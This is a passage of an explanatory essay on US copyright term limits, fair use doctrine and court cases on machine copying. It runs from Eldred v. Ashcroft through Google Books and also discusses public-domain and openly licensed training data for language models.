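Eric Eldred ran a free website of books whose copyrights had expired, and the 1998 act kept him from adding works from the 1920s. He and other users of old works sued. They accepted that life plus seventy years was a "limited" time for new works, as the Constitution requires, but argued that Congress could not extend copyrights it had already granted. Two lower courts ruled against them, and in January 2003 the Supreme Court did too, by seven votes to two.

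In *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2003) relied mainly on history. Congress had applied each earlier extension to existing copyrights as well as new ones, so that an author who sold a work a week before the new law would be no worse off than one who sold it the day after. She also rejected the claim that a "limited" term must stay fixed once Congress has set it, because the word meant "confined within bounds" in the eighteenth century, as it does now, and an extended term still has an end.

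Ginsburg then asked only whether Congress could rationally have thought the extension useful. The European Union had adopted life plus seventy years in 1993 and had told its members to deny the extra years to works from countries with shorter terms. By matching Europe's term, Congress could get American authors twenty more years of European royalties. Congress had also heard that people were living longer and having children later, and that owners would restore old films if they could still profit from them. The Court would not second-guess such judgments, "however debatable or arguably unwise they may be".

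Breyer thought the act failed even a fairly forgiving test. He imagined an author with a 1 per cent chance of writing something that would earn $100 a year for twenty years, starting seventy-five years from now. At 7 per cent interest, that prospect is worth less than seven cents today. The majority cited testimony from musicians, including Bob Dylan and Quincy Jones, that provision for their heirs had encouraged them to create. This is good evidence that royalties matter to artists, but it does little to show that royalties seventy-five years away affect whether they create.

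Breyer calculated that only about 2 per cent of copyrights between fifty-five and seventy-five years old still earned anything. Those brought in roughly $400 million a year, so the extension would transfer several billion dollars from audiences to owners. Anyone who wanted to copy works in the other 98 per cent would still have to find the owner and ask permission. Breyer also doubted the argument that the extension would align American terms with European ones. Works made for hire and works from before 1978 now had ninety-five years of protection in the United States and various other terms in Europe, so the act matched the two systems only for newer works by named individuals.

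Ginsburg replied that if a term worth 99.8 per cent of perpetuity was unconstitutional, then the 1976 act, at 99.4 per cent, "would surely fall" too, and perhaps even the acts of 1909 and 1831. She doubted that the framers had thought "in terms of the calculator rather than the calendar". This is a fair objection to using a percentage as the constitutional limit, but it doesn't answer Breyer's other point, that the last twenty years of protection gave the public almost no benefit. Breyer added that the 1976 act at least had a purpose, because it let the United States join the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which requires life plus fifty years.

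Eldred's side also argued that the extension restricted free speech. The Court declined to examine the act more strictly on that ground, because copyright already accommodates speech through the idea/expression distinction and fair use. But it limited this reasoning to cases where Congress, in Ginsburg's words, "has not altered the traditional contours of copyright protection". A statute that abolished fair use would therefore be much easier to challenge than one that only lengthened the term.

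Breyer objected that neither fair use nor the idea/expression distinction helps a teacher who wants a class to see an album of photographs from the Depression. The class needs whole pictures, not a description or a brief extract. He was right that expiry does something the other two limits can't, but no other justice joined his dissent. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented separately on the narrower ground that Congress could not extend existing copyrights.

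### *Golan v. Holder*

*Eldred* left open whether Congress could grant copyright in works already in the public domain. Congress had done this in 1994 for a large group of foreign works. Some had never had American protection because the United States had no copyright relations with their country, some were sound recordings from before 1972, and some had lost protection because the owner missed an American formality, such as renewal. The act gave these works the rest of the term they would otherwise have had. Sergei Prokofiev's *Peter and the Wolf* was among them, so orchestras that had been playing it without paying now needed permission.

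The conductor Lawrence Golan sued, along with other musicians and publishers. SCOTUSblog's *Golan v. Holder* records that the government won by six votes to two in January 2012, again in an opinion by Ginsburg. The U.S. Supreme Court (2012) noted that the act made some allowance for people who were already using the works. It held that neither the copyright clause nor the First Amendment makes the public domain "a territory that works may never exit".

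ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds Recopyright Law* reports that Breyer dissented again, this time joined by Justice Samuel Alito. He argued that the copyright clause, read together with the First Amendment, did not authorise the act. Restoring copyright in a symphony from 1936 can't encourage anyone to write it, because it already exists. The majority held that Congress may also promote learning by helping existing works circulate, and that full membership of the Berne Convention would do this.

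The treaty argument was stronger here than the European argument was in *Eldred*, because the Berne Convention does require members to protect many existing foreign works. But the decision makes expiry less dependable, because a publisher who prints a public domain work today has no constitutional guarantee that it will stay in the public domain.

### How long would be long enough?

Neither case required the Court to work out the best copyright term. In *Forever Minus a Day?*, Pollock (2008) estimated it at about fifteen years.

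Pollock compared two effects of adding a year to every copyright. Authors expect slightly more income, so they produce a few more works. But existing works that were about to leave copyright stay expensive for another year, and some readers who would have bought a cheap copy go without. The best term is the length at which the gain from new works no longer exceeds the loss to readers. The gain shrinks quickly as the term gets longer, because authors discount distant income and most works go out of fashion. The extra works that a longer term encourages are also likely to be marginal. In his slides, *How Long Should Copyright Last?*, an additional work is worth only about 12 per cent as much to the public as an average one.

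Pollock's estimate of the best term depends heavily on his inputs. If works lose 2 per cent of their appeal each year, the discount rate is 4 per cent and high prices cost readers 5 per cent of a work's value, he gets 51.8 years. If the three figures are 8, 8 and 20 per cent, he gets 6.5 years. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he is 99 per cent confident that the best term is no more than 38 years.

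That confidence is too high, because it accounts for errors in the model's inputs but not in the model itself. One term for every kind of work is a simplification. CREATe, a British copyright research centre, observes that people need more incentive to make an expensive film than a home video, and that some creators can recover their costs without copyright, for example by selling advertising. Still, even Pollock's 51.8 years is much shorter than life plus seventy. To adopt anything close to his estimate, a country would have to leave the Berne Convention or persuade the other members to change it.

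### Do old works need an owner?

One argument for long copyright terms is that works need an owner to keep them available. Jack Valenti, who represented the Hollywood studios, told Congress that "a public domain work is an orphan", with nobody responsible for keeping it alive. If he was right, books should become harder to buy once their copyright ends.

Jotwell describes how Paul Heald, a law professor, tested this by sorting a random sample of 2,300 new books on sale at Amazon by decade of first publication. At the time, works from before 1923 were out of copyright. Reason's *Disappearing Books* reports that Amazon offered more than three times as many new fiction books from the 1850s as from the 1950s, although publishers had brought out far fewer in the 1850s. The number of books fell going back through the protected decades, then rose sharply where the public domain began.

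Part of this comes from counting the same book more than once, because several publishers can sell a book that is out of copyright. Heald found a median of four editions for each public-domain title and divided his figures by four to correct for this. According to *The Hole in Our Collective Memory*, the gap in the twentieth century remained "quite dramatic". But if the 1850s' threefold lead in the best-known comparison is a count of editions, dividing by four could eliminate it. The finding would then be that a much smaller stock of old novels has survived about as well as a much larger stock of newer ones, which is still the opposite of what Valenti predicted. Readers can also find second-hand copies of many 1950s novels, so "vanished" means only that nobody sells them new.

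The evidence on films supports the same conclusion but is weaker. According to a brief Breyer cited, only 63 of 1,200 silent films from the 1920s that were still under copyright were available on DVD. A non-profit archive had put 1,001 public-domain films online for free. Both figures came from opponents of the extension, and nobody had matched the two groups for popularity.

Liebowitz and Margolis (2005), in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, give the best defence of long terms. They point out that the books people buy last longer than the average suggests. In a sample of 236 books from the 1920s, 41 per cent were still in print after fifty-eight years, as were 54 per cent of the best-sellers. Most titles in Heald's gap were probably never popular, so copyright isn't the only reason they disappeared. But their obscurity doesn't explain why availability rises again for books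 old enough to be in the public domain.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that a small rise in royalties could produce many new works if many authors are just short of being able to afford to write. This is possible in principle, but they offer no evidence that many authors are in this position, and an extra $165 on $50,000 would have to be enough to change their decision.

Liebowitz and Margolis's other argument is that a single owner can act as a steward, preventing uses that would damage a character's value, as the owner of a lake can prevent overfishing. A film of Dr. Seuss's *How the Grinch Stole Christmas!* cost more than $125 million in 2000. They ask whether a studio would have spent so much if anyone could have put the Grinch into pornography or cigarette advertisements just before the premiere. A. A. Milne's first Winnie-the-Pooh book entered the public domain in the United States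 in 2022, and a low-budget horror film about Pooh appeared the next year. Disney still sells Pooh to children, so the damage seems to have been slight, though the same may not be true of less famous characters.

A renewal system like the one Landes and Posner proposed in 2003 would partly satisfy both sides. Owners could keep renewing a copyright for a fee. The owners of the Grinch would pay, while most of the missing novels of the 1950s would enter the public domain because nobody thought them worth the fee. But a valuable work might never enter the public domain.

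### What expiry gives to model builders

A developer who wants training data that no copyright owner can object to can use expired works, but these include almost nothing modern. If an author wrote a text in 2020 and dies in 2060, copyright protects it through 2130. A staff reporter's article from 2020 stays protected through 2115. Under the maximum term set in 1790, everything published through 1997 would be free to use today, and under Pollock's fifteen-year term, everything published through 2010 would be.

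The dates also differ between countries. Agatha Christie's *The Murder at the Vicarage*, from 1930, entered the public domain in the United States in 2026 but remains protected in Britain through 2046, because Christie died in 1976. Many American books published between 1931 and 1963 are also out of copyright because their owners never renewed it, but the records have to be checked for each title.

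Developers can also use text under open licences, which is still in copyright but which anyone may copy, often on condition that they credit the author. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, computer code, old books and government documents. The researchers trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar computing budgets but used unlicensed text.

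This is good evidence that a small, useful model doesn't need unlicensed text. It is harder to extend to the best models, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and developers now train on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than fifteen trillion tokens in 2024. Common Corpus, an open collection assembled by the French company Pleias, has about two trillion. Harvard's Institutional Books, released in 2025, contains 983,004 public-domain volumes and about 242 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of what Meta used. Open licences also carry a risk, because people sometimes post others' work under a licence they had no right to grant.

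A few researchers have trained models on old text alone, usually to study the past rather than to avoid lawsuits. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and trained a twin on modern web pages for comparison. Talkie came close to the twin on basic language and arithmetic but did worse on general knowledge, even when the researchers left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Scanning errors in old print probably explain some of the difference. Talkie's training text also predates the Second World War, the discovery of DNA's structure and the invention of the transistor. Anyone may state facts about these, but most of the books and articles that explain them are still under copyright.

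## How do courts decide whether a use is fair?

Anyone who copies those newer books and articles without a licence needs a legal defence that applies while copyright lasts. In the United States the main one is fair use, which judges developed from English cases about abridged books long before Congress put it in a statute.

### From Washington's letters to section 107

Jared Sparks edited George Washington's papers in twelve volumes totaling nearly 7,000 pages. Charles Upham then wrote a two-volume life of Washington for school libraries, much of it told through Washington's own letters. Of its 866 pages, 353 matched passages in Sparks's edition, and 319 of those contained material that Sparks was the first to print.

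Sparks's publishers sued, and Justice Joseph Story ruled for them in *Folsom v. Marsh* (1841). Story accepted that a reviewer may quote at length to criticise a book, but not to give people a substitute for it. To tell the difference, he wrote, judges must look at "the nature and objects of the selections made", the quantity and value of the material, and how far the use might reduce sales or "supersede the objects" of the original. Upham had taken only about 5 per cent of Sparks's edition, but he had chosen the most interesting letters and printed them whole. Story also reasoned that if Upham could take 319 letters, a second bookseller could take 500 and a third 1,000, until the copyright was worthless. He barred the sale of any copy containing the letters, but regretted it because he admired the project.

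*Folsom v. Marsh*, the case that supplied the formula for fair use, went against the copier. Bracha (2008), in *Commentary on Folsom v. Marsh (1841)*, observes that it expanded copyright as well as laying the foundations of the fair use defence. English judges had long allowed "fair abridgements" of protected books. Justice Story still allowed them, but only if the abridger had really condensed the material rather than relying on "the facile use of the scissors".

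Congress wrote the doctrine into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2008) prints the section with its legislative history. The section lists criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that may be fair, but none of them is automatically fair. The judge must consider at least four factors, which closely follow Story's list. The House committee conceded that "no real definition of the concept has ever emerged", and said it wanted to restate the judges' doctrine without changing it.

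| Factor | What the judge considers | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Whether the copier does something new with the work or uses it as its owner would, and whether the copier profits | The new work itself, and how the copier sells it |
| Nature of the copied work | Whether it is factual or imaginative, published or unpublished | The original and its publishing history |
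| Amount and importance of the part taken | How much of the original the copier took, how central that part is, and whether the purpose required it | A comparison of the two works, and testimony about which passages matter |
| Effect on the market for the original or its value | Whether copies could replace the original or licensed versions of it, especially if many people did the same | Sales figures, surveys, and licences that the owner has sold or refused |

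Judges weigh the factors together rather than counting how many favor each side. Suppose a critic quotes four lines of a new twenty-line poem to show that its rhymes are clumsy, and a greeting-card company prints the same four lines inside a birthday card. Both take the same amount of the same imaginative work. But the critic needs the lines to make the point, and nobody will read the review instead of the poem. The company wants the lines because they are attractive, and it could have paid the poet for them. The purpose affects how much a person may take, and the amount taken affects the likely damage to the market.

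### Recording television at home

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. They argued that people who taped television programmes infringed copyright, and that Sony was liable for selling them the machine. Surveys by both sides found that most owners used it mainly for time-shifting, or recording a programme, watching it once at a more convenient time and then erasing it.

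The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios* (1984). Copying a whole work usually counts against fair use, but Justice John Paul Stevens thought it mattered less in this case because the broadcaster had already invited viewers to watch the whole programme free. He gave more weight to the evidence about the market. The studios admitted they had suffered no harm so far. In Sony's survey, 81.9 per cent of recorder owners watched at least as much ordinary television as before, and only a quarter fast-forwarded through the advertisements.

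Stevens held that an owner who objects to a noncommercial use must show "some meaningful likelihood" of future harm. He also held that selling copying equipment does not by itself make the seller liable for customers' infringements if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses. The ruling covered only time-shifting, so it left open whether viewers could build permanent libraries of tapes.

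The appeals court had ruled against Sony because it thought a fair use must be "productive", and a viewer who tapes a film creates nothing. Stevens replied that a hospital patient who tapes a missed programme also benefits, and that productivity is only one consideration. The dissenters would have required less proof from the studios, because the harm from a new technology is hard to show in advance. The worry was reasonable, but the studios' predictions proved poor, and they later earned large sums by selling and renting films on tape to people who owned video recorders.

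### Three hundred words from a president's memoirs

A year later the Court ruled against a magazine that had copied far less. Gerald Ford had written his memoirs, and *Time* had agreed to pay $25,000, half of it in advance, to print 7,500 words about his pardon of Richard Nixon before the book came out. Someone secretly gave the manuscript to Victor Navasky, editor of *The Nation*, who quickly wrote a 2,250-word article that quoted 300 to 400 words of Ford's prose. *Time* cancelled its extract and refused to pay the remaining $12,500.

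In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Court held by six votes to three that the use was unfair. Anyone could report the facts in the manuscript, but *The Nation* had used Ford's words to publish first, which *Time* was paying to do. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave great weight to an author's right to decide when a work first appears. The quotations were a tiny part of the manuscript, but she agreed with the trial judge that they were "the heart of the book". They also made up at least 13 per cent of the article. Navasky had said he used quotations because a paraphrase could not convey Ford's certainty. O'Connor took this as evidence that he wanted Ford's expression and not only the facts.

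O'Connor called market effect "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use", and thought the lost $12,500 unusually clear proof of it. The proof was less clear than she thought, because *The Nation* could lawfully have published every fact in the manuscript, and that news alone might have led *Time* to cancel. The appeals court had ruled for *The Nation* partly for this reason. O'Connor answered that once a copyright owner links a loss to the infringement, the infringer must prove that the loss would have happened without it. That rule makes sense when a copier has mixed lawful and unlawful material, but it is hard on a journalist, who can seldom prove what another editor would have done.

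The federal appeals court in New York then became so strict about unpublished writing that biographers feared quoting any private letter. In 1992 Congress added a sentence to section 107 stating that a work's unpublished status does not by itself rule out fair use.

### Parody and transformative use

Pierre Leval was a trial judge in New York who had ruled on several fair use disputes. The appeals court disagreed with two of his decisions, including one about a biography of J. D. Salinger. In *Toward a Fair Use Standard* (1990), Leval admitted that his decisions had followed no consistent theory, and he thought the same was true of other judges' decisions. He proposed that judges ask mainly whether a use is transformative. A transformative use takes the original as raw material and uses it in a different way or for a different purpose, to produce new information, art or understanding. Quoting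 a novel to explain its faults is transformative in this sense, unlike reprinting its best chapter.

The Supreme Court adopted the idea four years later in a case about a song parody. In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew offered to pay for permission to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", but the publisher, Acuff-Rose, refused. The group released its version anyway, turning the original's dream woman into a "big hairy woman". Acuff-Rose sued after the record had sold nearly 250,000 copies. An appeals court ruled for Acuff-Rose, relying on a sentence in *Sony* under which every commercial use was presumed unfair.

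In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the presumption that commercial use is unfair. Justice David Souter wrote that newspapers, critics and publishers nearly all work for profit, so the presumption would leave little of fair use. He said judges should ask whether the new work merely replaces the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". The more transformative the work is, the less its commercial character counts against it.

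Souter's opinion also changed how the other factors apply to parody. The group had copied the song's first line and its famous bass riff, which were arguably its heart. But listeners have to recognise the target, so a parodist can hardly avoid copying the memorable part. On market effect, Souter distinguished sales lost because a parody replaces the original from sales lost because it makes people dislike the original. A parody may destroy a song's sales, as a harsh review may close a play, but copyright does not protect the owner from losses caused by ridicule. The owner can't claim lost fees for parody licences either, because few songwriters would license an attack on their work. Lawyers in the AI cases now dispute how far this focus on substitution limits the harms a court may count.

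Souter gave satire less room than parody. A comedian who borrows Orbison's tune to mock Orbison's sentimentality has a reason to use that song, but one who borrows it to mock a politician could have written a new tune. The distinction is harder to apply when a song mocks both. The Court sent the case back without finally deciding whether 2 Live Crew's song was fair. It wanted evidence on whether the song would hurt sales of non-parody rap versions of Orbison's song and whether the group had repeated the riff too often, but the parties settled.

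### Warhol's portrait of Prince

Transformative use soon conflicted with the owner's right to control derivative works. A film of a novel adds actors, music and a new interpretation, but the film-maker still needs a licence. The law professors Balganesh and Menell note that the Supreme Court avoided this problem in *Campbell*. Lower courts afterwards treated some artworks as transformative largely because they had a new look or message.

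The Court returned to the question in a case about a portrait of the musician Prince. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use her picture of Prince as a reference, one time only. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a purple silkscreen for the magazine and then fifteen more works from the same photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the Andy Warhol Foundation licensed an orange version to the publisher Condé Nast for $10,000, for use in a commemorative magazine, and Goldsmith received nothing.

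In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Court decided by seven votes to two that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith. The foundation had not asked it to review the other three factors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor considered only the 2016 licence, and gave no opinion on whether Warhol could lawfully make, display or sell the pictures. Goldsmith also licensed portraits of Prince to magazines, so the two images served much the same commercial purpose. The foundation therefore needed a good reason for copying her photograph. It said Warhol was commenting on celebrity, but that comment did not target Goldsmith's picture. Sotomayor held that new meaning alone was not enough, because otherwise the owner's right to derivative works would have very little effect.

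Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the majority had ignored what Warhol added to the photograph. *Utility Copyright and Fair Use after Warhol* (2023) quotes her complaint that the majority belonged to the "'I could paint that' school of art criticism". She had a point about creativity, since painters have always reworked each other's pictures. But Warhol's skill doesn't explain why a magazine should pay his foundation rather than the photographer, when either could have supplied the portrait.

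The majority's method makes planning difficult because an artist starting to paint can't know which later uses will be lawful. Displaying a silkscreen in a museum or printing it in a book on twentieth-century art might be fair, as Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a concurring opinion, while printing the same silkscreen on a magazine cover might be unfair.

### Transformation or market failure?

Before Leval focused on what the copier adds, Gordon (1982), in *Fair Use as Market Failure*, had proposed a theory based on whether the copier could have bought permission. Normally, someone who values a use at more than the owner's price can buy permission. Gordon would excuse an unlicensed use when market failure prevents such a deal, the use benefits society, and excusing it would not substantially weaken the owner's incentive to create.

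Markets can fail because bargaining costs too much. Suppose a viewer would pay 50 cents to record an episode, but finding the owner and agreeing on terms would cost $20. They won't make a deal, even if the owner would accept 25 cents. Allowing the recording helps the viewer, and the owner loses no sale. A market can also fail because the owner wants to prevent criticism, as when Acuff-Rose turned down 2 Live Crew's offer to pay, or because a use benefits many people who will never pay for it, as scholarship often does.

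Leval's and Gordon's theories disagree about home taping. The viewer has a weak case under Leval's, because watching a film a day later adds nothing to it, but a strong one under Gordon's, because millions of households could not negotiate with every studio. If a website sold permission to record for 50 cents a time, Gordon's main reason for excusing the viewer would disappear, but the use would be no more or less transformative, which is what matters to Leval.

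Each theory explains something the other misses. Leval's gives judges a reason to protect a historian who quotes a document to analyse it, even if the owner would sell a licence. Gordon's explains why a use that creates nothing can still be fair. Judges have mostly used Leval's vocabulary since *Campbell* but have not abandoned Gordon's concern. O'Connor had cited her article in *Harper & Row* and observed that publishers and magazines already had a working market in politicians' memoirs. Gordon later complained, in *Excuse and justification in the law of fair use*, that courts and commentators had often misapplied it. For example, reducing her theory to bargaining costs leaves out the critic whose target refuses to license at any price.

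### When the owner could have sold a licence

If easy licensing weakens a claim to fair use, copyright owners may be able to defeat the defence by offering licences. The leading case on this problem is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied journal articles and filed them for later reference, and a group of publishers sued. To keep the trial manageable, the two sides focused on one randomly chosen scientist and eight articles he had copied from the *Journal of Catalysis*. Leval, the trial judge, ruled for the publishers, and the appeals court in New York agreed by two votes to one.

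The publishers had little evidence that photocopying reduced their subscriptions, but their claim about lost licence fees was stronger. Texaco could have bought a licence from the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells photocopying permissions for many publishers, so every unpaid copy deprived the publishers of a fee.

An owner can claim a lost fee for any unpaid use. If a poet announces that reviewers must pay $50 per quotation, the poet can claim to lose $50 on every free quotation. But the poet has lost money only if the law required the reviewer to pay, and that is what the judge is trying to decide. Counting every such fee as harm would make the market factor favour the owner in every case.

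Chief Judge Jon Newman acknowledged this circularity and addressed it by counting lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". He found that the Center had created a workable market for photocopying. Judge Dennis Jacobs argued in dissent that such a market could not fully develop unless courts first rejected Texaco's defence.

Jacobs was right that Newman's limit leaves the reasoning circular. The limit does exclude fees that nobody ordinarily charges, such as the poet's, but an industry can still extend its rights by setting up a licensing scheme and waiting for cautious users to join. In *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007), James Gibson describes how this happens. A film studio pays to license a poster in the background of a scene to avoid any risk of a lawsuit, other studios copy the practice, and a judge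 later treats the payments as proof of a market.

Judges can reduce the problem by considering the purpose of the use first. In 2006 the same appeals court considered an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced seven concert posters and tickets at a small size. The publisher had tried to buy a licence but could not agree on a price with the owner. The court held the use fair because the pictures served as historical evidence in a timeline, and it refused to count the lost fee against the publisher. It reasoned that a copyright owner can't take over a transformative market by offering licences in it. This reasoning protects historians, but it makes more depend on the meaning of "transformative", which divided the justices in *Warhol*.

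### Is fair use predictable?

Critics have long complained that nobody can know in advance whether a use is fair. Lawrence Lessig's *Free Culture* (2004) described fair use as merely "the right to hire a lawyer", and David Nimmer's *Fairest of Them All* (2003) suggested that Congress might as well have given judges a dartboard. *Reconstructing the Fair Use Doctrine* (Fisher, 1988) blamed judges for drawing on four incompatible philosophical traditions, and noted that *Sony* and *Harper & Row* set no rule for future disputes.

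The leading cases seem to support them. In *Sony*, *Harper & Row*, *Campbell* and *Warhol*, the appeals court reversed the trial judge every time, and in all but *Warhol* the Supreme Court then reversed the appeals court. But the Supreme Court chooses difficult cases, often because judges disagree about them, so these reversals are weak evidence about ordinary disputes.

Barton Beebe's *An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions, 1978–2005* (2008) analysed 306 opinions and found that defendants almost always lost when the judge found market harm and almost always won when the judge found none. *Is Transformative Use Eating the World?* (2020), by Clark Asay and colleagues, found a similar pattern for the purpose of the use, with defendants winning 94 per cent of the time when the court held that the use was transformative.

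These figures show that judges' conclusions are consistent with their reasons, but not that a lawyer could have predicted either. A judge may decide who should win and then describe the market in a way that supports that decision. Beebe thought judges used the market factor to combine their findings on the other three.

Matthew Sag's *Predicting Fair Use* (2012) addressed this objection by using facts known to the parties before any ruling, such as whether the defendant copied the whole work. Defendants did better when they had copied only part of it, and when they had moved the material into a different kind of work, for example from an imaginative work to an informative one. Judges were therefore responding to the facts fairly consistently. Pamela Samuelson reached a compatible conclusion in *Unbundling Fair Uses* (2009) by reading the cases and sorting them into groups such as criticism,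 news reporting, teaching and personal use. She argued that decisions within each group are reasonably consistent. Leval (2015) likewise recalled that criticism, parody, reviews and scholarly analysis were widely thought likely to be fair even before *Campbell*.

All of these studies cover only disputes that reached a judge. As with the idea/expression distinction, the clearest cases are missing, so the law looks less certain than it is. The studies also leave out film-makers who cut a scene or paid for a licence because a lawsuit would have cost too much. A film-maker in that position may not risk going to court even with a 90 per cent chance of winning.

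Fixed limits would be easier to follow, but they would have changed the outcome of some cases. A limit of 1,000 words would have excused *The Nation*, and a ban on copying whole works would have made everyone who taped a television programme an infringer. Publishers and teachers did agree on numerical guidelines for classroom copying in 1976, but these set only a minimum. They let a teacher copy, among other things, a complete poem of under 250 words or a prose extract of up to 1,000 words if there is no time to ask permission, and copying more may still be fair.

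Flexible factors avoid both results, but people have to wait for judges to apply them to each new kind of copying. A lawyer can advise a book reviewer with some confidence because reviewers have quoted books for centuries. Lawyers had much less precedent to rely on when companies began copying whole libraries by machine.

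## When may a machine copy whole works?

Companies that copy by machine usually copy whole works, which normally counts against fair use. But US appeals courts have excused several of these companies since 1992, mostly because the public never received the full copies.

### Taking software apart

In the early 1990s the game company Accolade wanted to make games for Sega's Genesis console. Sega would grant a licence only if it manufactured all of Accolade's games, so Accolade bought a console and three Sega cartridges and worked out how they communicated. The programs on the cartridges were in machine code, which people can hardly read. Accolade's engineers copied them in full, translated the copies into more readable instructions and compared the results. They then wrote a manual of the technical requirements for running a game on the console, which Accolade used to write its own games.

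In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit agreed with Sega that each of these working copies was a reproduction, but held that the copying was fair use. The requirements for compatibility are methods, which copyright does not protect, and Accolade could discover them only by copying the programs. If the court had forbidden the copying, Sega would have controlled a method without getting a patent. The ruling applies only when there is no other way to reach the unprotected material and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting it.

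Eight years later the same court excused Connectix, a company that had repeatedly copied the control software of Sony's PlayStation while writing a program that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. It competed directly with the console and may well have reduced Sony's sales, but the court held that copyright in the software did not give Sony a monopoly over machines that play its games.

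In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the copied code stayed in the finished product. Google copied about 11,500 lines from Java, a programming platform that Oracle later bought, into its Android phone system. These lines name common tasks, such as finding the larger of two numbers, and fix the commands that call them up. Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks. The copied lines were only 0.4 per cent of the Java code in question, so the case did not involve copying a whole work. The Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, assumed that copyright covered the lines, but thought they were closely tied to unprotected methods and that Google had taken only what programmers needed to use their existing skills on a new kind of device.

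### Image search and student essays

Search engines copy works to help people find them. Arriba Soft's program collected pictures from the web, made a small, low-resolution version of each and deleted the full-size copy. The photographer Leslie Kelly found thirty-five of his pictures in the index. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that the thumbnails were fair use. Kelly meant his photographs to be enjoyed, while the thumbnails helped people find pictures and became blurry when enlarged.

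*Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) was harder because Perfect 10, which published photographs of nude models, already licensed reduced versions for mobile phones. A trial judge thought that Google's thumbnails could replace those versions. The Ninth Circuit reversed because Perfect 10 had not shown that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone.

The copies in *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) were even less visible. Schools in Virginia and Arizona made pupils submit their essays through Turnitin, which compares each essay with a large archive, then adds it to the archive to check later ones. Four pupils sued. The federal appeals court in Richmond held that the archive was fair use, because the software only looked for matching text and didn't use the essays as pieces of writing. The pupils also argued that nobody would buy their essays if Turnitin could catch the buyer. The court accepted that demand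 might fall, but reasoned that an archive that exposes a copied essay doesn't replace the original. *Campbell* had treated sales lost to a harsh parody in the same way.

### Twenty million books

In 2004 Google began scanning the collections of large university libraries. It kept digital copies and gave each library copies of its own books. Several libraries then pooled their copies in HathiTrust, a shared collection that soon held more than ten million works. Readers who searched the collection for a phrase saw only which pages of which books contained it, and how often.

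The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued the libraries and Google. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the federal appeals court in New York held that the search service was transformative. The Guild argued that the libraries could have paid for a licence to make the books searchable. The court refused to count that fee as market harm, because a list of page numbers does not replace a book sale. This avoids the circular reasoning that troubled the judges in *Texaco*.

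HathiTrust also gave blind readers the full text of books in a form that a computer could read aloud. The court did not consider this transformative, since blind people read a novel for the same reasons as everyone else. It still ruled that the use was fair, partly because publishers made so few accessible editions.

Google went further by showing readers some of the text. By the time of *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), it had scanned more than twenty million books. A search displayed up to three snippets from a book, each usually about an eighth of a page. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, and showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, where a few lines may be all a reader wants. Researchers working for the plaintiffs spent weeks trying to extract as much text as they could but never got more than 16 per cent of a book, in scattered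 fragments.

Leval, by then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion in Google's favour. He accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets. A student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can find the year, 1921, in a snippet from a biography and never buy the book, but the biographer's copyright doesn't cover that fact. In considering the amount copied, Leval gave the most weight to how much of it the public could see. He warned that the case tested the boundaries of fair use, and that a service that let people read substantial parts of the books would probably have crossed them.

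### The principle of non-expressive use

Matthew Sag, a law professor, had proposed a more general explanation in *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology* (2009). He argued that copyright gives authors control over the communication of their original expression to the public, so a copy that communicates none of it is a non-expressive use and should normally be lawful. For example, using a program to count how often a novel uses the word "whale" doesn't replace a sale the way a pirated copy might, because nobody reads the novel.

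His argument extends the idea/expression distinction to computers. A patient historian could go through a library's books and record when American authors switched from "the United States are" to "the United States is", without needing permission. A computer can do the same work across millions of books, but it has to copy them first. If that copying infringed, copyright would in practice make such facts unavailable, even though it doesn't protect facts.

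The principle fits Turnitin and HathiTrust's search service well. It fits some of the other cases less well, because thumbnails and snippets show people a little expression, and Android contained the copied lines. Section 107 doesn't mention non-expressive use. Judges usually reached the same result by calling the copying transformative, which leaves them free to consider what else the copier did.

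James Grimmelmann, another law professor, raised a deeper objection in *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016). The cases let a company copy millions of books as long as people don't read them, while a student who copies one book to read it may infringe. It is odd for a law meant to spread knowledge to treat machines better than readers. Sag would answer that the student's copy, unlike the machine's, can replace a purchase. That answer holds as long as the machine's product doesn't replace a purchase in some other way.

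### When customers receive the work itself

TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the speech on them searchable. For about $500 a month, a political campaign or company could find every mention of its name, watch clips of up to ten minutes, and save and share them. Fox News sued over the clips but did not challenge the search function.

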